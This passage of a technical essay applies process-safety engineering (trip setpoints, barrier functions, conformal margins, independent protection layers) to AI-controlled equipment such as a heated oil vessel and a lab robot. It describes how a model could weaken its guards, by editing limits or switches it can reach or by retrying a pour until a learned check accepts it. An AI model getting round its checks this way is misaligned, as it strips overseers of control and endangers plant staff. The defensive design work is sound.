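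| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h, the person's travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 m |
| S_r, the robot's travel before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s, the robot's braking distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C, the intrusion allowance | | 0.10 m |
| Z_d + Z_r, the errors in the two positions | | 0.05 m |
| S_p | | 1.04 m |

The intrusion allowance covers the distance a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. According to COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a test protocol for collaborative robots, this distance depends on the sensor's type and on how and where it is mounted. Of the two position errors, the robot's is usually negligible. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives the robot's error as about 0.1 millimetres, so nearly all of the 5 centimetres comes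 from the error in locating the person.

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement. The robot can't control that movement, but it can stop sooner so that the person covers less distance in the meantime. At half the speed and with the same braking force, it stops in 0.15 seconds instead of 0.3. The person then covers 0.40 metres and the robot about 0.09, and the separation distance falls from 1.04 to 0.64 metres. The safety system has to recalculate the distance continuously as the speeds change. Marvel and Norcross describe this monitoring as the job of external systems that observe the robot's workspace, which makes it more like the vessel's trip than its command check.

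The reaction time in the formula must be the worst case. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the functional safety standards require worst-case execution times and an allowance for hardware faults. This can make the required separation distance much larger when a neural network locates the person. If the network occasionally makes the robot react in 0.35 seconds instead of 0.1, the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second for another 0.25 seconds. The separation distance must therefore increase by 0.65 metres, to 1.69 metres, even if the delay is rare.

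The framework in the same paper leaves out the braking distance, on the grounds that its main purpose is to avoid having to stop the robot. In the example, that would reduce the distance from 1.04 metres to 0.89. The shorter distance may be enough for deciding when to slow down, but it is too short for stopping, so a separate emergency stop would still need the full formula. COVR's test protocol can show whether a calculated distance is sufficient by measuring the gap that remains after the robot has stopped completely.

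### A margin that changes with the state

A fixed temperature limit doesn't account for how fast the vessel is heating. If the vessel reaches 180 °C while heating at 0.3 °C a second, stored heat will carry the oil to 185 °C, where the trip ends the batch, even if the command check turns the heater off at once. The same limit works well when the vessel heats slowly.

A control barrier function deals with this by limiting how fast the system may approach the boundary. Like a barrier certificate, it uses a function h that falls to zero at the edge of the allowed region. For the command check, h = 180 − T, where T is the oil temperature. The check accepts a command only if

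dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. Since h falls exactly as fast as T rises, this means that

dT/dt ≤ α × (180 − T).

With α = 0.02 per second, the permitted heating rates are:

| Oil temperature | Fastest permitted heating |
|---|---|
| 165 °C | 0.30 °C/s |
| 175 °C | 0.10 °C/s |
| 179 °C | 0.02 °C/s |
| 180 °C | none |

Below 165 °C the check never intervenes, because the heater can't warm the oil faster than 0.3 °C a second. Above 165 °C, the check slows the heating. If the oil always heats at the fastest permitted rate, the remaining distance to 180 °C halves every 35 seconds and never reaches zero.

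Hobbs and colleagues explain that the term with α makes the rule apply everywhere and relaxes it away from the boundary. In theory, it would be enough to forbid any further rise exactly at the boundary, but the boundary has no thickness, so that rule would be of little practical use. A small α makes the intervention start early and act gradually, while a large α makes it abrupt and close to the limit. With α = 0.1 per second, the vessel could heat at full speed up to 177 °C, and the stored heat would then take it to 182 °C. So α has to suit what the equipment can do.

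The simple formula also leaves out a delay in the vessel. A new power setting warms the heating element first and the oil only later. At the moment of the command, the rate at which the oil is heating doesn't depend on the command, so the condition can't be used to separate good commands from bad ones. Hobbs and colleagues note that the method needs a function whose rate of change responds directly to the command, and refer to "high order" barrier functions for systems without one. For the vessel, an easier remedy is to replace T with T plus the stored heat (E in the earlier calculations), because heater power changes that sum immediately.

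The mathematics also assumes that the check runs continuously. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) points out that this takes too much computation, so real systems check at intervals and act on old information in between. Suppose the vessel's check runs once a minute. At 175 °C it permits the oil to heat by 0.1 °C a second, and at that rate the oil reaches 181 °C, above the limit, by the next check. Under this rule, the interval must stay below 1/α, which is 50 seconds here.

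The paper's solution is to calculate in advance how long an approval stays valid. At run time, the scheduler compares the approval's age with that limit and uses a fallback if no new result arrives before the approval expires. Only the advance calculation needs a model of the plant. At full power, the vessel's heater takes about 17 seconds to bring the oil from 175 °C to 180 °C, so an approval given at 175 °C should expire within 17 seconds. Such a limit is useful for a language model, whose response time can vary a lot.

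### Testing the worst state

A reading of 175 °C may mean that the oil is at 177. The robust form of the barrier condition requires the inequality to hold for every state that the reading allows. With an uncertainty of 2 °C, the permitted rate at a reading of 175 is

0.02 × (180 − 177) = 0.06 °C/s,

instead of 0.10. At a reading of 178 the check permits no heating, and above 178 it demands cooling.

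Disturbances are handled the same way. If a reaction in the oil can add up to 0.02 °C a second without warning, the heater may contribute only 0.04 of the allowed 0.06 °C a second. As in the Simplex rule, the condition has to hold for every disturbance in a specified set. Hobbs and colleagues note that this gives an infinite number of conditions, but if the set has flat sides, like a box, testing its corners is enough. The vessel has two uncertain quantities, the thermometer error and the heat from the reaction, so the box has four corners. The worst corner combines a thermometer that reads 2 °C low with the strongest reaction.

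The robust condition is stricter than the root-sum-square method used for the trip setpoint because it allows for all the errors coinciding, while root-sum-square relies on that being unlikely. This gives a stronger guarantee, but it can rule out almost all operation of a system with ten uncertain quantities. The condition also requires a firm bound for each quantity. An engineer can usually find one for a thermometer, but it is much harder to bound the error of a neural network that predicts the oil temperature ten minutes ahead.

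### Margins learned from data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past errors into a margin without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose the harness predicts the peak temperature of each batch, and there are records of how far the real peak exceeded the prediction in 100 earlier batches. The designer sorts the 100 errors from smallest to largest. For a 5 percent chance of a miss, the margin is the error in position

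0.95 × 101 = 95.95, rounded up to 96.

If the 96th-smallest error is 3.1 °C, the harness adds 3.1 °C to every predicted peak. If the next batch is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that the order of the batches carries no information, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the margin only if it is in the top five, so the probability is 5/101, just under 5 percent.

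The guarantee holds for any predictor, however bad, but only on average across batches. If one batch in twenty runs with a fouled cooling coil, the margin could fail on every one of those batches and still hold for 95 percent of batches overall. An operator who knows that the coil is fouled today therefore can't rely on the 95 percent figure.

It is also an average over the sets of records that the designer might have collected, and an unlucky set gives too small a margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a stricter version that holds for the records actually collected, with a chosen confidence 1 − δ. Where α now stands for the permitted share of misses and n for the number of records, it replaces α with

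α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 batches and 5 percent for both α and δ, the margin becomes the 989th error instead of the 951st. With fewer than 600 batches, the formula gives no margin. The formula uses more batches than this kind of guarantee needs. The nuclear 95/95 criterion is a similar guarantee, and the largest of 59 independent errors satisfies it, because the chance that all 59 fall within the lowest 95 percent of the error distribution is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent.

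Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. *Neural Barriers* (2026), which combines barrier functions with a learned model of the system, calls it a strong assumption for time series. Two temperatures measured a minute apart are related, and equipment ages. In that paper's simulations, a controller that learned while running started with a less accurate model and a wide margin, then narrowed the margin as it collected data. Starting with a wide margin and narrowing it later is sensible, but the method still assumes exchangeability.

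Using the margin can invalidate the data it was calculated from. Once the harness applies it, the commands change, and the vessel passes through states that are rare in the old records. The paper on robust conformal controllers therefore adds a term, M, that bounds how much the change of controller can increase the error. The guarantee then depends on that bound being correct, and setting it requires some of the physical knowledge that the statistical method was supposed to make unnecessary.

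Coverage also doesn't reflect the size of a miss. A peak 0.1 °C above the predicted range and one 40 °C above it each count as one miss. Adaptive methods widen the margin after a miss and narrow it after a success, which keeps the long-run share of misses near its target but doesn't account for their size. For the vessel, a single large miss could cause harm. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) presents an adaptive method that also accounts for cost.

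The percentages are also modest by the standards of safety engineering. If the harness made one prediction a minute, a 5 percent miss rate would mean 72 misses a day. A miss rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 records, and one in a million requires 999,999. A conformal margin can make sense for a command check with a trip behind it, but it would be a weak basis for the trip itself.

### A margin of time

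Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, applies conformal prediction to time. A learned controller steers a simulated spacecraft and adapts when its actuators develop faults. A shield with a latch, which puts the spacecraft into a safe hold and keeps it there, suppressed even a capable controller, which is a drawback of latches that otherwise suit language models well. Shojaei's remedy is a "recovery-deadline certificate", also the subject of a companion paper, *Conformal Recovery-Deadline Certificates for Runtime Assurance of Adapting Controllers* (2026). With the certificate, the controller stayed autonomous 94.5 percent of the time, and the shield still caught cases in which the controller failed to recover.

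Such a deadline gives the controller a fixed time to recover and triggers an intervention if that time runs out. If a designer has recorded 100 successful recoveries, setting the deadline at the 96th shortest recovery time would interrupt at most about 5 percent of comparable recoveries. This limits needless interventions but not accidents, because the calculation doesn't include what happens to the machine during the wait. The deadline is therefore suitable only where the machine can stay safe for the whole wait. If the vessel's trip waited 60 seconds for a model to correct its mistake, the oil could heat up by 18 °C, which is more than the trip's whole safety margin.

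The spacecraft results also depended heavily on the range of the training data. Within the range of faults used in training, the controller recovered from 94.4 percent of faults that changed an actuator's strength. Beyond that range, a retrained version recovered from 57 to 67 percent, and adding four times as much data from the original range made its performance worse. A deadline based on recovery times recorded within the training range would not be valid outside it.

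### Safety margin against operating margin

Normal operation is at 175 °C and the safety limit is 200 °C, a difference of 25 °C. The trip point, at 185 °C, divides this into an operating margin of 10 °C and a safety margin of 15 °C. Moving the trip point increases one margin and reduces the other by the same amount.

A small change in the trip setpoint can greatly change how often the trip activates. Suppose the temperature varies around 175 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the trip takes one reading a minute. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, one exceeds a setpoint of 185 °C about once in six and a half years. If a cautious engineer lowers the setpoint to 183 °C, this happens about every three weeks. Real readings are neither independent nor exactly normal, so these figures show only the scale of the effect. The command check at 180 °C would act about nine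 times a day, which is acceptable because only a little heating is lost each time.

How often the trip acts depends as much on the controller as on the setpoint. If a new version of the language model holds the temperature less steadily, with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C, the trip at 185 °C also acts about every three weeks. The safety margin hasn't changed, but the plant has become a nuisance to run, and operators have a reason to switch the trip off. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the effects of their actions, argues that a system that often stops unnecessarily has not resolved the conflict between safety and usefulness, and that tests should therefore report false alarms and task success along with margins and latency.

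Better equipment can improve both margins. If the vessel's trip responded in 10 seconds instead of 20, the delay would require 3 °C less margin, and the setpoint could rise to 188 °C with the same protection. Halving the measurement uncertainty would gain only 1 °C. The delay and the overshoot make up 11 of the 15 °C, so a faster sensor and a heater that stores less heat are probably better investments than a more accurate thermometer.

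### Hazards without a scale

All these methods need a measurable quantity and a value at which it becomes dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues write each safety constraint as an inequality on the system's state, such as two aircraft staying at least 30 metres apart. They also quote the view that specification is "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems.

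Some hazards have a scale that nobody has measured yet, such as the concentration of a poisonous vapour. The setpoint method would apply to that concentration if there were a suitable sensor. Other hazards have no useful scale. If a laboratory robot can pour from two bottles and one holds a chemical that reacts violently with the oil, there is no quantity to set a margin on, so the check can only allow or forbid pouring from each bottle.

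Uncertainty in such cases takes the form of a set of possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for systems with separate states, whose learned perception can mistake one state for another. The method uses conformal prediction to account for these errors and restricts the agent's actions accordingly. For the robot, the set from a camera image might include both the harmless chemical and the dangerous one as possible contents of the bottle, and the shield would then block pouring. This is like testing the hottest temperature consistent with a reading, although the guarantee is statistical.

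A list of dangerous combinations, however, has no allowance for mistakes. If the designers set the vessel's safety limit 1 °C too high, the 2 °C allowance covers the error. But if they leave a dangerous chemical off the list, the check will let the robot pour it every time.

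## How independent must the final check be?

If a dangerous chemical is missing from one check's list, a second check that uses the same list will miss it too. An extra layer reduces the risk only if it sometimes works when the others fail. A dangerous command to the vessel overheats the oil only if the command check and the trip both fail, and how often both fail depends largely on what they have in common.

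### The arithmetic of shared failures

Two layers that each fail on one demand in 100 would both fail on one in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a thermometer they share. That cause disables both layers on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of demands. The remaining failures, with a probability of 0.009 in each layer, are still independent. Together the layers now fail on

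0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

of demands, about eleven times as often as before. If β is the fraction of failures with a shared cause and p is each layer's probability of failure, the general formula is

βp + (1 − β)²p².

| Failures with a shared cause | Both layers fail on |
|---|---|
| None | 1 demand in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If two layers each fail on one demand in 100, a shared cause behind even 1 percent of each layer's failures doubles the probability that both fail, from 0.0001 to about 0.0002. If the shared cause is behind 10 percent of failures, a third layer with the same weakness hardly helps, since 0.001 + 0.009³ is still about 0.001. A shared cause raises the joint probability by a smaller factor when one of the layers is weak. If the command check fails on one demand in 10 and the trip on one in 100, a shared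 cause with a probability of 0.001 raises the joint probability only from 0.001 to about 0.0019.

A single fault can also create a demand and disable the protection against it. Suppose the vessel's controller and its trip use the same thermometer, which starts to read 30 °C low. The controller heats the oil to 205 °C, past the safety limit, while the trip still receives a reading of 175 °C. For this demand the trip's probability of failure is 1, not 0.01. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in process plants, requires designers to consider such connections (IEC, 2003). It adds that they may be impossible to recognise before the protection system has been designed.

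Nobody can measure β for a new harness until it has failed many times, and IEC accepts a qualitative assessment instead. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, have little doubt that a second, differently built component makes a system more reliable. But they consider it very difficult to say by how much, and warn against simply assuming that the failures are independent. A designer who can't defend a figure for β should probably work on removing the shared parts.

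### Four tests for a protection layer

Process engineers usually do this arithmetic in a layer of protection analysis, which lists the causes of an accident and multiplies their frequency by the failure probability of each layer. Only an independent protection layer gets full credit for reducing the risk. An annex to IEC 61511, published in Britain as the British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3:2003*, sets four tests that a layer must pass to qualify. The annex bases its method on a 1993 book from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

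| Test | Requirement | The vessel's trip | The command check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Its only purpose is to deal with one hazardous event | Prevents overheating only | Enforces many unrelated rules |
| Independent | It doesn't depend on the other layers | Has its own sensor and contactor | Runs alongside the rest of the harness |
| Dependable | Its design deals with random and systematic faults | Has a fixed function | May change with every update |
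| Auditable | People can test it regularly | A technician heats the sensor and sees whether the contactor opens | A tester sends it bad commands, but only ones somebody has thought of |

A random fault, such as contacts that weld together, comes from wear or chance. A systematic fault, such as a wrong limit, is there from the start and causes a failure whenever certain conditions arise. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are systematic. Running two copies of the same command check doesn't protect against them.

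Regular testing has a direct effect on the probability of failure. Suppose the trip's contacts weld shut on average once in 50 years. Nobody notices, because the trip seldom acts. If a technician tests it every T years, the contactor's average probability of failure on demand is roughly

failure rate × T / 2.

With yearly tests that is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, and with a test every five years it is 0.05. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* notes that people often don't consider auditability until someone has to do the audit.

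The annex also sets minimums of a 100-fold reduction in risk and an availability of 0.9. That availability is too low for that reduction, because a layer that is out of action a tenth of the time can reduce risk only tenfold. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, accepts layers with a tenfold reduction in a podcast from Kenexis, the safety consultancy he runs. He also describes seven criteria there, including security against tampering and control of later changes. Both matter for a harness whose developers update it every week.

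Primatech, another consultancy, points out that a layer can qualify as protection against one accident but not another. For example, the command check does not qualify when the heater switch sticks.

### What the command check and the trip share

Established industries misjudge independence too. After a fuel tank overflowed and the vapour exploded at Buncefield in England, operators of similar sites analysed their own protection against overfilling. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reviewed a number of these analyses, and *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* lists the errors it found, including ignoring common-cause failures of equipment and counting the benefit of human tasks twice. The same double counting could happen with a harness if one person both approves the model's commands and answers the temperature alarm.

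A trip added to an existing harness can easily end up as a second program that runs on the same computer and reads the same thermometer. To be independent, the trip has to be separate from the harness in at least five ways.

The sensor matters most, because a false reading affects the model, the command check and the trip at once. IEC allows a control system and a safety system to share a sensor only after an analysis of the added risk. For the vessel, a hardwired thermal cut-out would avoid the problem. In one common type, liquid in a metal bulb expands as it warms and pushes open a switch in the heater's circuit, without software. But if the bulb sits at the same height as the thermometer, a drop in the oil level leaves both measuring air. Marszal gives a similar example in which dirty fluid can plug two flow sensors at the same time, even though they have separate connections to the pipe.

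Independence can also cost some margin. If the cut-out is accurate only to 6 °C, where the electronic trip managed 2, the earlier calculation gives a trip setpoint of

200 − 6 − 6 − 5 − 2 = 181 °C.

With the temperature variation assumed earlier, a simple cut-out would interrupt the process about twice a day, so an electronic temperature limiter with its own sensor and a fixed function would be a better choice for this vessel. The simple cut-out would suit a vessel that runs further below its limit.

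A shared limits file is easier to overlook. If someone enters the trip's 185 °C limit as 365, the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and both programs read the file in Celsius, neither will ever act. The remedy is to set the trip's limit on the device itself and have a second person calculate it from the original data. Both limits still depend on the same data sheet, so if it gives the wrong temperature for when the seal softens, both will be wrong even if separate devices enforce them.

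If both checks run on one host computer, a crash can stop them together and leave the heater at its last setting. Running them as separate programs only partly solves this. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an operating system for robots in which the agent and the software that carries out its plans run as separate processes and exchange information through shared text files. A crash in one process need not stop the other, but a full disk could affect both. The system's safety layers include constraints local to each robot, which may be more independent, depending on where they run. A standby computer is also only a partial solution. Marszal explains that it takes over only if the system detects the fault in the main computer, and that the two have firmware and other parts in common.

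The vessel's trip therefore needs either its own processor or a circuit that doesn't use one. It should also hold its contactor closed with a current, so that a power cut switches the heater off. The cooling needs to keep working when the power fails, for example through a valve that a spring then opens.

Shared network credentials connect devices that otherwise look separate. If the harness uses the same account to command the heater and to change the trip's settings, one mistake with that account can affect both. The simplest trip has no network connection. If operators want to see its status on a screen, it can send readings out over a one-way link.

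Finally, the same engineer or coding model may have written both checks. If the author forgot that stored heat keeps warming the oil, the command check and the trip will both act too late, even if they run on separate computers. Using two different coding models may not help much, because they could have learned the same habits from similar code. An off-the-shelf limiter is more independent, since its manufacturer knew nothing about the harness. Someone who wrote neither check should choose the limiter's setting and test it on the real vessel.

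### Beyond the model's reach

An ordinary controller can only change the heater's power. A capable agent may also be able to edit files, run code and change the settings of other systems, so it must not have write access to the check, its limits or its off switch. This applies even if nobody expects the model to misbehave, because a well-meant edit to the limits can do as much damage as a hostile one.

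The IEC standard covered much of this long before such agents existed. A note on safety systems that also perform other functions defines adequate independence in terms of access as well as faults. Programming access to the software for those other functions must not be able to cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. The standard also requires write protection for sensors with adjustable settings, unless a safety review allows otherwise, and key locks or passwords on bypass switches. The operators' interface must not allow changes to the safety program, and engineers may have to disconnect programming panels during normal operation.

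For the vessel, this could mean a temperature dial under a locked cover and a bypass switch that needs a physical key. An alarm should stay on while the trip is bypassed. The command check is software, so a person should review each new version and install it from an account that neither the model nor its tools can use. The check also needs its own source of measurements, because if it reads the temperature from a file the model maintains, the model can still affect the result.

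The model can read the trip's setpoint and status without making the check less independent, and it probably should, because it can then plan to stay well below the limit.

Legitimate changes do become slower. Suppose the vessel sometimes holds another oil, with a safety limit of 170 °C. IEC permits a safety system to use different setpoints for different recipes, selected through its operator interface. The model can request the change, but a person turns the selector. Without a selector, the trip would have to use the lower setpoint for every batch, which would rule out the usual 175 °C process.

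The designers should be able to show that they met the requirement. They can list every file, account and device that the model's tools can change, then confirm on the installed system that the list includes no part of the check. They need to repeat this whenever the model is given a new tool.

### The case for simple guards

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on critical computer systems for decades, argue that this experience applies to AI. If engineers can't get strong assurance for one component, the architecture has to compensate with another. They compare relying on adjustments to the AI model itself to having a fox guard a henhouse. They recommend an external guard instead, a relatively simple monitor like those in run time assurance, which keeps operation inside a "viability domain" where safety holds. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, uses a few measurements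 of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity instead of a detailed picture of the core.

Hobbs and colleagues noted that a simple mechanism is easier to verify than a complex one. A trip with one temperature input and a range of 240 degrees needs only a few hundred tests to cover every whole degree. A check with ten inputs of 100 possible values each has 100¹⁰ combinations, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Mathematical proof can replace much of that testing, but somebody has to write the proof and justify its assumptions.

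A simple guard may, however, be too crude for the task. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard where a result is hard to produce but easier to check. Heating the oil properly involves judgements about quality, time and energy, while checking that it is below 185 °C takes one comparison. For a robot that tidies a kitchen, deciding whether it is safe to put a particular pan on a particular shelf may require nearly as much understanding as the tidying itself. A crude guard could limit the arm's speed and force, but it wouldn't stop the robot from putting a hot pan on a plastic box. If the designers tighten the guard until it prevents every such accident, the robot may get nothing done.

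One solution is to change the workplace to suit the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers may constrain the world to match their models. For the laboratory robot with two bottles, staff could lock the dangerous chemical in a cabinet the arm can't reach, so no check has to recognise the bottle. Another solution is to use a simple guard against the worst accidents and put a more elaborate check, even a second AI model, in front of it for the rest. The elaborate check can then make mistakes without exposing anyone to the worst harm.

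The case for guards rests on engineering experience, not on trials with AI systems. That experience also shows that simplicity doesn't help when the safety requirements are wrong. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements; the failures were in the requirements themselves. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

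### How much credit can a software check claim?

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction factor to below 10 for a control system not built to the standard. Marszal reports that the 2016 edition allows at most 10, which means one failure in ten demands. IEC did not write this rule for language models, but there is no obvious reason to credit a harness on an ordinary computer with more risk reduction than a plant's control system. Years of trouble-free operation don't raise the limit. In a worked example from the British Standards Institution, the team used a failure probability of 0.1 even though the production staff had never seen a failure that would disable the temperature control loop.

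Designers also cannot claim a factor of 10 for every rule in the harness. Marszal illustrates this with a furnace that heats liquid in tubes, which can burst if the flow stops. The control system may sound an alarm so that an operator acts, and may also turn the flame down to its minimum. Analysts may count both protections if a pump failure stopped the flow, but only one if the control system itself caused the problem. By the same reasoning, a harness that passes a bad command from the model to the heater counts as one layer of protection at most. A permission check, a range check, a rate limit and an approval screen on the same computer would together count for a factor of 10, not 10,000.

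The reason is again the shared part. Suppose several layers each fail on one demand in 10, and their common processor accounts for one failure in 1,000 demands. Two layers give a combined probability of

0.001 + 0.099² ≈ 0.011,

which is a risk reduction of about 93. A third raises it to only about 500, where independent layers would give 1,000. Marszal describes the same pattern in his own analyses: a shared processor still allows a factor of 100, but not 1,000. This holds only if the layers have separate sensors, input and output cards, and devices to carry out the action.

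IEC also bars designers from assuming in the safety case that an ordinary control system causes fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in eleven years. Good test results for a language model would not justify a lower figure under this rule. With the cap of 10, the designers of a vessel without a trip could claim at best one accident from such failures in about 114 years.

A software check can be credited with more risk reduction if its builders follow the whole IEC standard, including the required testing, fault detection and independent assessment. The standard then assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) based on the probability of failure. SIL 1 covers risk reduction factors from 10 to 100, SIL 2 from 100 to 1,000 and SIL 3 from 1,000 to 10,000. These figures apply to the complete safety function, from the sensor to the device that acts. Suppose the vessel's trip has a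 sensor that fails on 0.4 percent of demands, a contactor that fails on 0.5 percent and a program that fails on 0.01 percent. The total is about 0.91 percent, a risk reduction factor of about 110, which is just inside SIL 2. Ruling out program failures with a perfect proof would lower the total to 0.90 percent, while halving the contactor's failures would lower it to 0.66 percent.

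## Can the final check itself be an AI model?

The vessel's trip reads one temperature and opens one contactor, but some accidents begin while every temperature is normal. Suppose the laboratory robot from the earlier example tops up the heated oil from its two bottles, and last night somebody refilled bottle B with a strong oxidiser, which reacts violently with hot oil. The language model proposes "add 50 ml from bottle B". The command check permits up to 100 ml at a time, the arm may use bottle B, and the vessel has room, so the command passes.

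The trip can't prevent this accident, because the oxidiser is already in the vessel when the oil reaches 185 °C, and switching off the heater doesn't stop the reaction. The final check for this hazard is whatever examines the pour before it happens, and a volume limit doesn't depend on what is in the bottle. A learned check, trained on examples instead of following written rules, might do better. It could be an image model that inspects the bottle through a camera, or a second language model that reads the command together with the laboratory's notes.

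### Hazards that depend on meaning

The strongest argument for a learned check is that some hazards depend on what words mean or what a scene looks like, and nobody can list them all beforehand. For example, a technician would stop on seeing a bottle with "do not use" written on it or a cloth lying across the heater. For such hazards, the alternative to an unreliable learned check may be no check. If one pour in 1,000 would use the wrong chemical and the learned check catches nine in ten of those, accidents fall from one in 1,000 pours to one in 10,000.

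Language models that talk to people raise the same problem. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out that a reply can help in one context and do harm in another, so static rules catch only the obvious violations. In their system, a second model, the observer, compares each proposed action with written constraints and can block it, ask for a new one or redirect the conversation. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They don't claim that it gives absolute guarantees, and holding a conversation is very different from controlling a vessel of hot oil. But both involve the trade-off they describe, in which a guard that covers more enforces its constraints more weakly.

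Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, go further and argue that no single guard can certify everything. They divide safety into three parts according to when the necessary information becomes available. For the pour, the parts would be:

- Before anyone looks at the laboratory, a check can compare the plan with policy, such as a rule against mixing oxidisers with oil.
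- Once the sensors have reported, a check can ask whether bottle B really contains what the plan assumes.
- During the pour, a check can watch the flow and the temperature.

One objection is that a single check just before the pour could have all the information about the plan and the bottle. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a check would contain the separate stages. That is fair, but it means their claim is about how to organise the checking, not how many devices to buy.

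Their way of combining the layers differs from the multiplication used for independent protection layers, because here each layer deals with a different way of going wrong. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all of them hold is at least

1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) − (1 − p₃).

Suppose the two conventional layers each hold with probability 0.999 and the learned one with 0.95. The bound is then 1 − 0.001 − 0.001 − 0.05 = 0.948. Making the conventional layers perfect would raise it only to 0.95. So if only the learned check can detect a hazard, a better trip can't make up for a weak learned check.

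### What a second model shares with the first

Putting a guardrail around an AI model is a popular idea. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a paper on the subject, asks whether the idea is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific controls. One objection to using a second model as the guardrail is that, although it is a separate program, it may fail on the same inputs as the first if the two are similar.

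An ordinary accuracy test can overstate how much a learned check reduces risk. Suppose the image model misses 2 percent of wrong bottles in a set of random photographs, which looks like a fiftyfold reduction in risk. The harness needs the check only when the controlling model has chosen the wrong bottle, often because glare hid part of the label or an old label was still on the glass. If the check misses half of those cases, it only halves the number of accidents. Developers should therefore test a learned check on the actual mistakes of the model it guards. The earlier arithmetic on shared failures also applies, but the shared fraction is hard to estimate here because each new version of either model can change it.

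*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which adopts the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, accepts that a monitor may itself use AI if its designers can justify how independent it is from the system it monitors. It lists ways to make two models differ: separate teams, different training data and labelling rules, different hardware, and different sensors. Different sensors would probably help most with the bottle, because glare can't mislead a model that uses a chemical sensor instead of a camera. The report also mentions training a smaller network on the main one's output to predict how far to trust it. This is convenient but seems a poor choice for a final check, because the smaller network may learn the larger one's errors.

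A model's confidence in its answer isn't a safe substitute for independence either. The same report warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence, and that both unfamiliar scenes and small disturbances to an image can cause this.

Engineers can also reduce how much depends on the learned check. Workplace safety has long ranked controls from most to least effective, usually in the order elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and protective equipment. For the oxidiser, a laboratory could

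1. stop keeping the oxidiser in that room,
2. use a milder chemical in its place,
3. fit its bottles with a connector that doesn't match the arm's pump,
4. have two people sign for every refill,
5. put a blast screen and goggles between the staff and the vessel.

A learned check would be an engineering control at best, and the odd-sized connector is a better one because it works in the dark and never needs retraining. The connector doesn't solve the problem completely, since somebody could still pour the oxidiser into an ordinary bottle. But each step up the hierarchy of controls leaves fewer dangerous pours for the learned check to catch.

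Designers can sometimes replace a judgement that requires understanding with a measurement. Suppose 50 ml of the oxidiser would heat the oil by 40 °C, and smaller amounts would heat it in proportion. A fixed rule could make the arm add 1 ml, wait a minute with the heater steady, and continue only if the temperature has risen by less than 0.4 °C. The oxidiser would raise it by 0.8 °C, so the rule would stop the pour without identifying the chemical. Chemists use small test additions for a similar reason. The rule wouldn't catch a reaction that starts an hour later or gives off a poisonous gas without much heat. The case for including a learned check in the harness is strongest where no such measurement exists.

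### Refusals only

A design between these two positions lets a learned check refuse a command that the fixed checks accept, but never approve one that they refuse. The harness sends only commands that both accept, so every command it sends has passed the fixed checks, whatever the learned check does. An attacker who takes over the learned check can stop the work, but can't get a 500 ml pour past a 100 ml limit. The code that combines the two verdicts, not the learned check's prompt, has to enforce this rule.

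The backup action must bypass the learned check because, as with the rate limit earlier, a refusal can itself cause harm. The learned check should run before the fixed ones, because an image model might take several seconds and the fixed checks need the latest state.

Repeated attempts can wear the learned check down. Language models usually include some randomness, so the same question can get a different answer the second time. If the check wrongly accepts a dangerous pour one time in ten, and its answers are independent, a model that proposes the pour ten times gets it accepted at least once with probability

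1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A model can do this without bad intentions, because agents routinely retry failed steps. The remedy is a latch that makes the harness block all pours from that bottle after one refusal, until a person has examined it. The harness has to attach the latch to the bottle, not to the text of the command, so that rewording the command doesn't release it.

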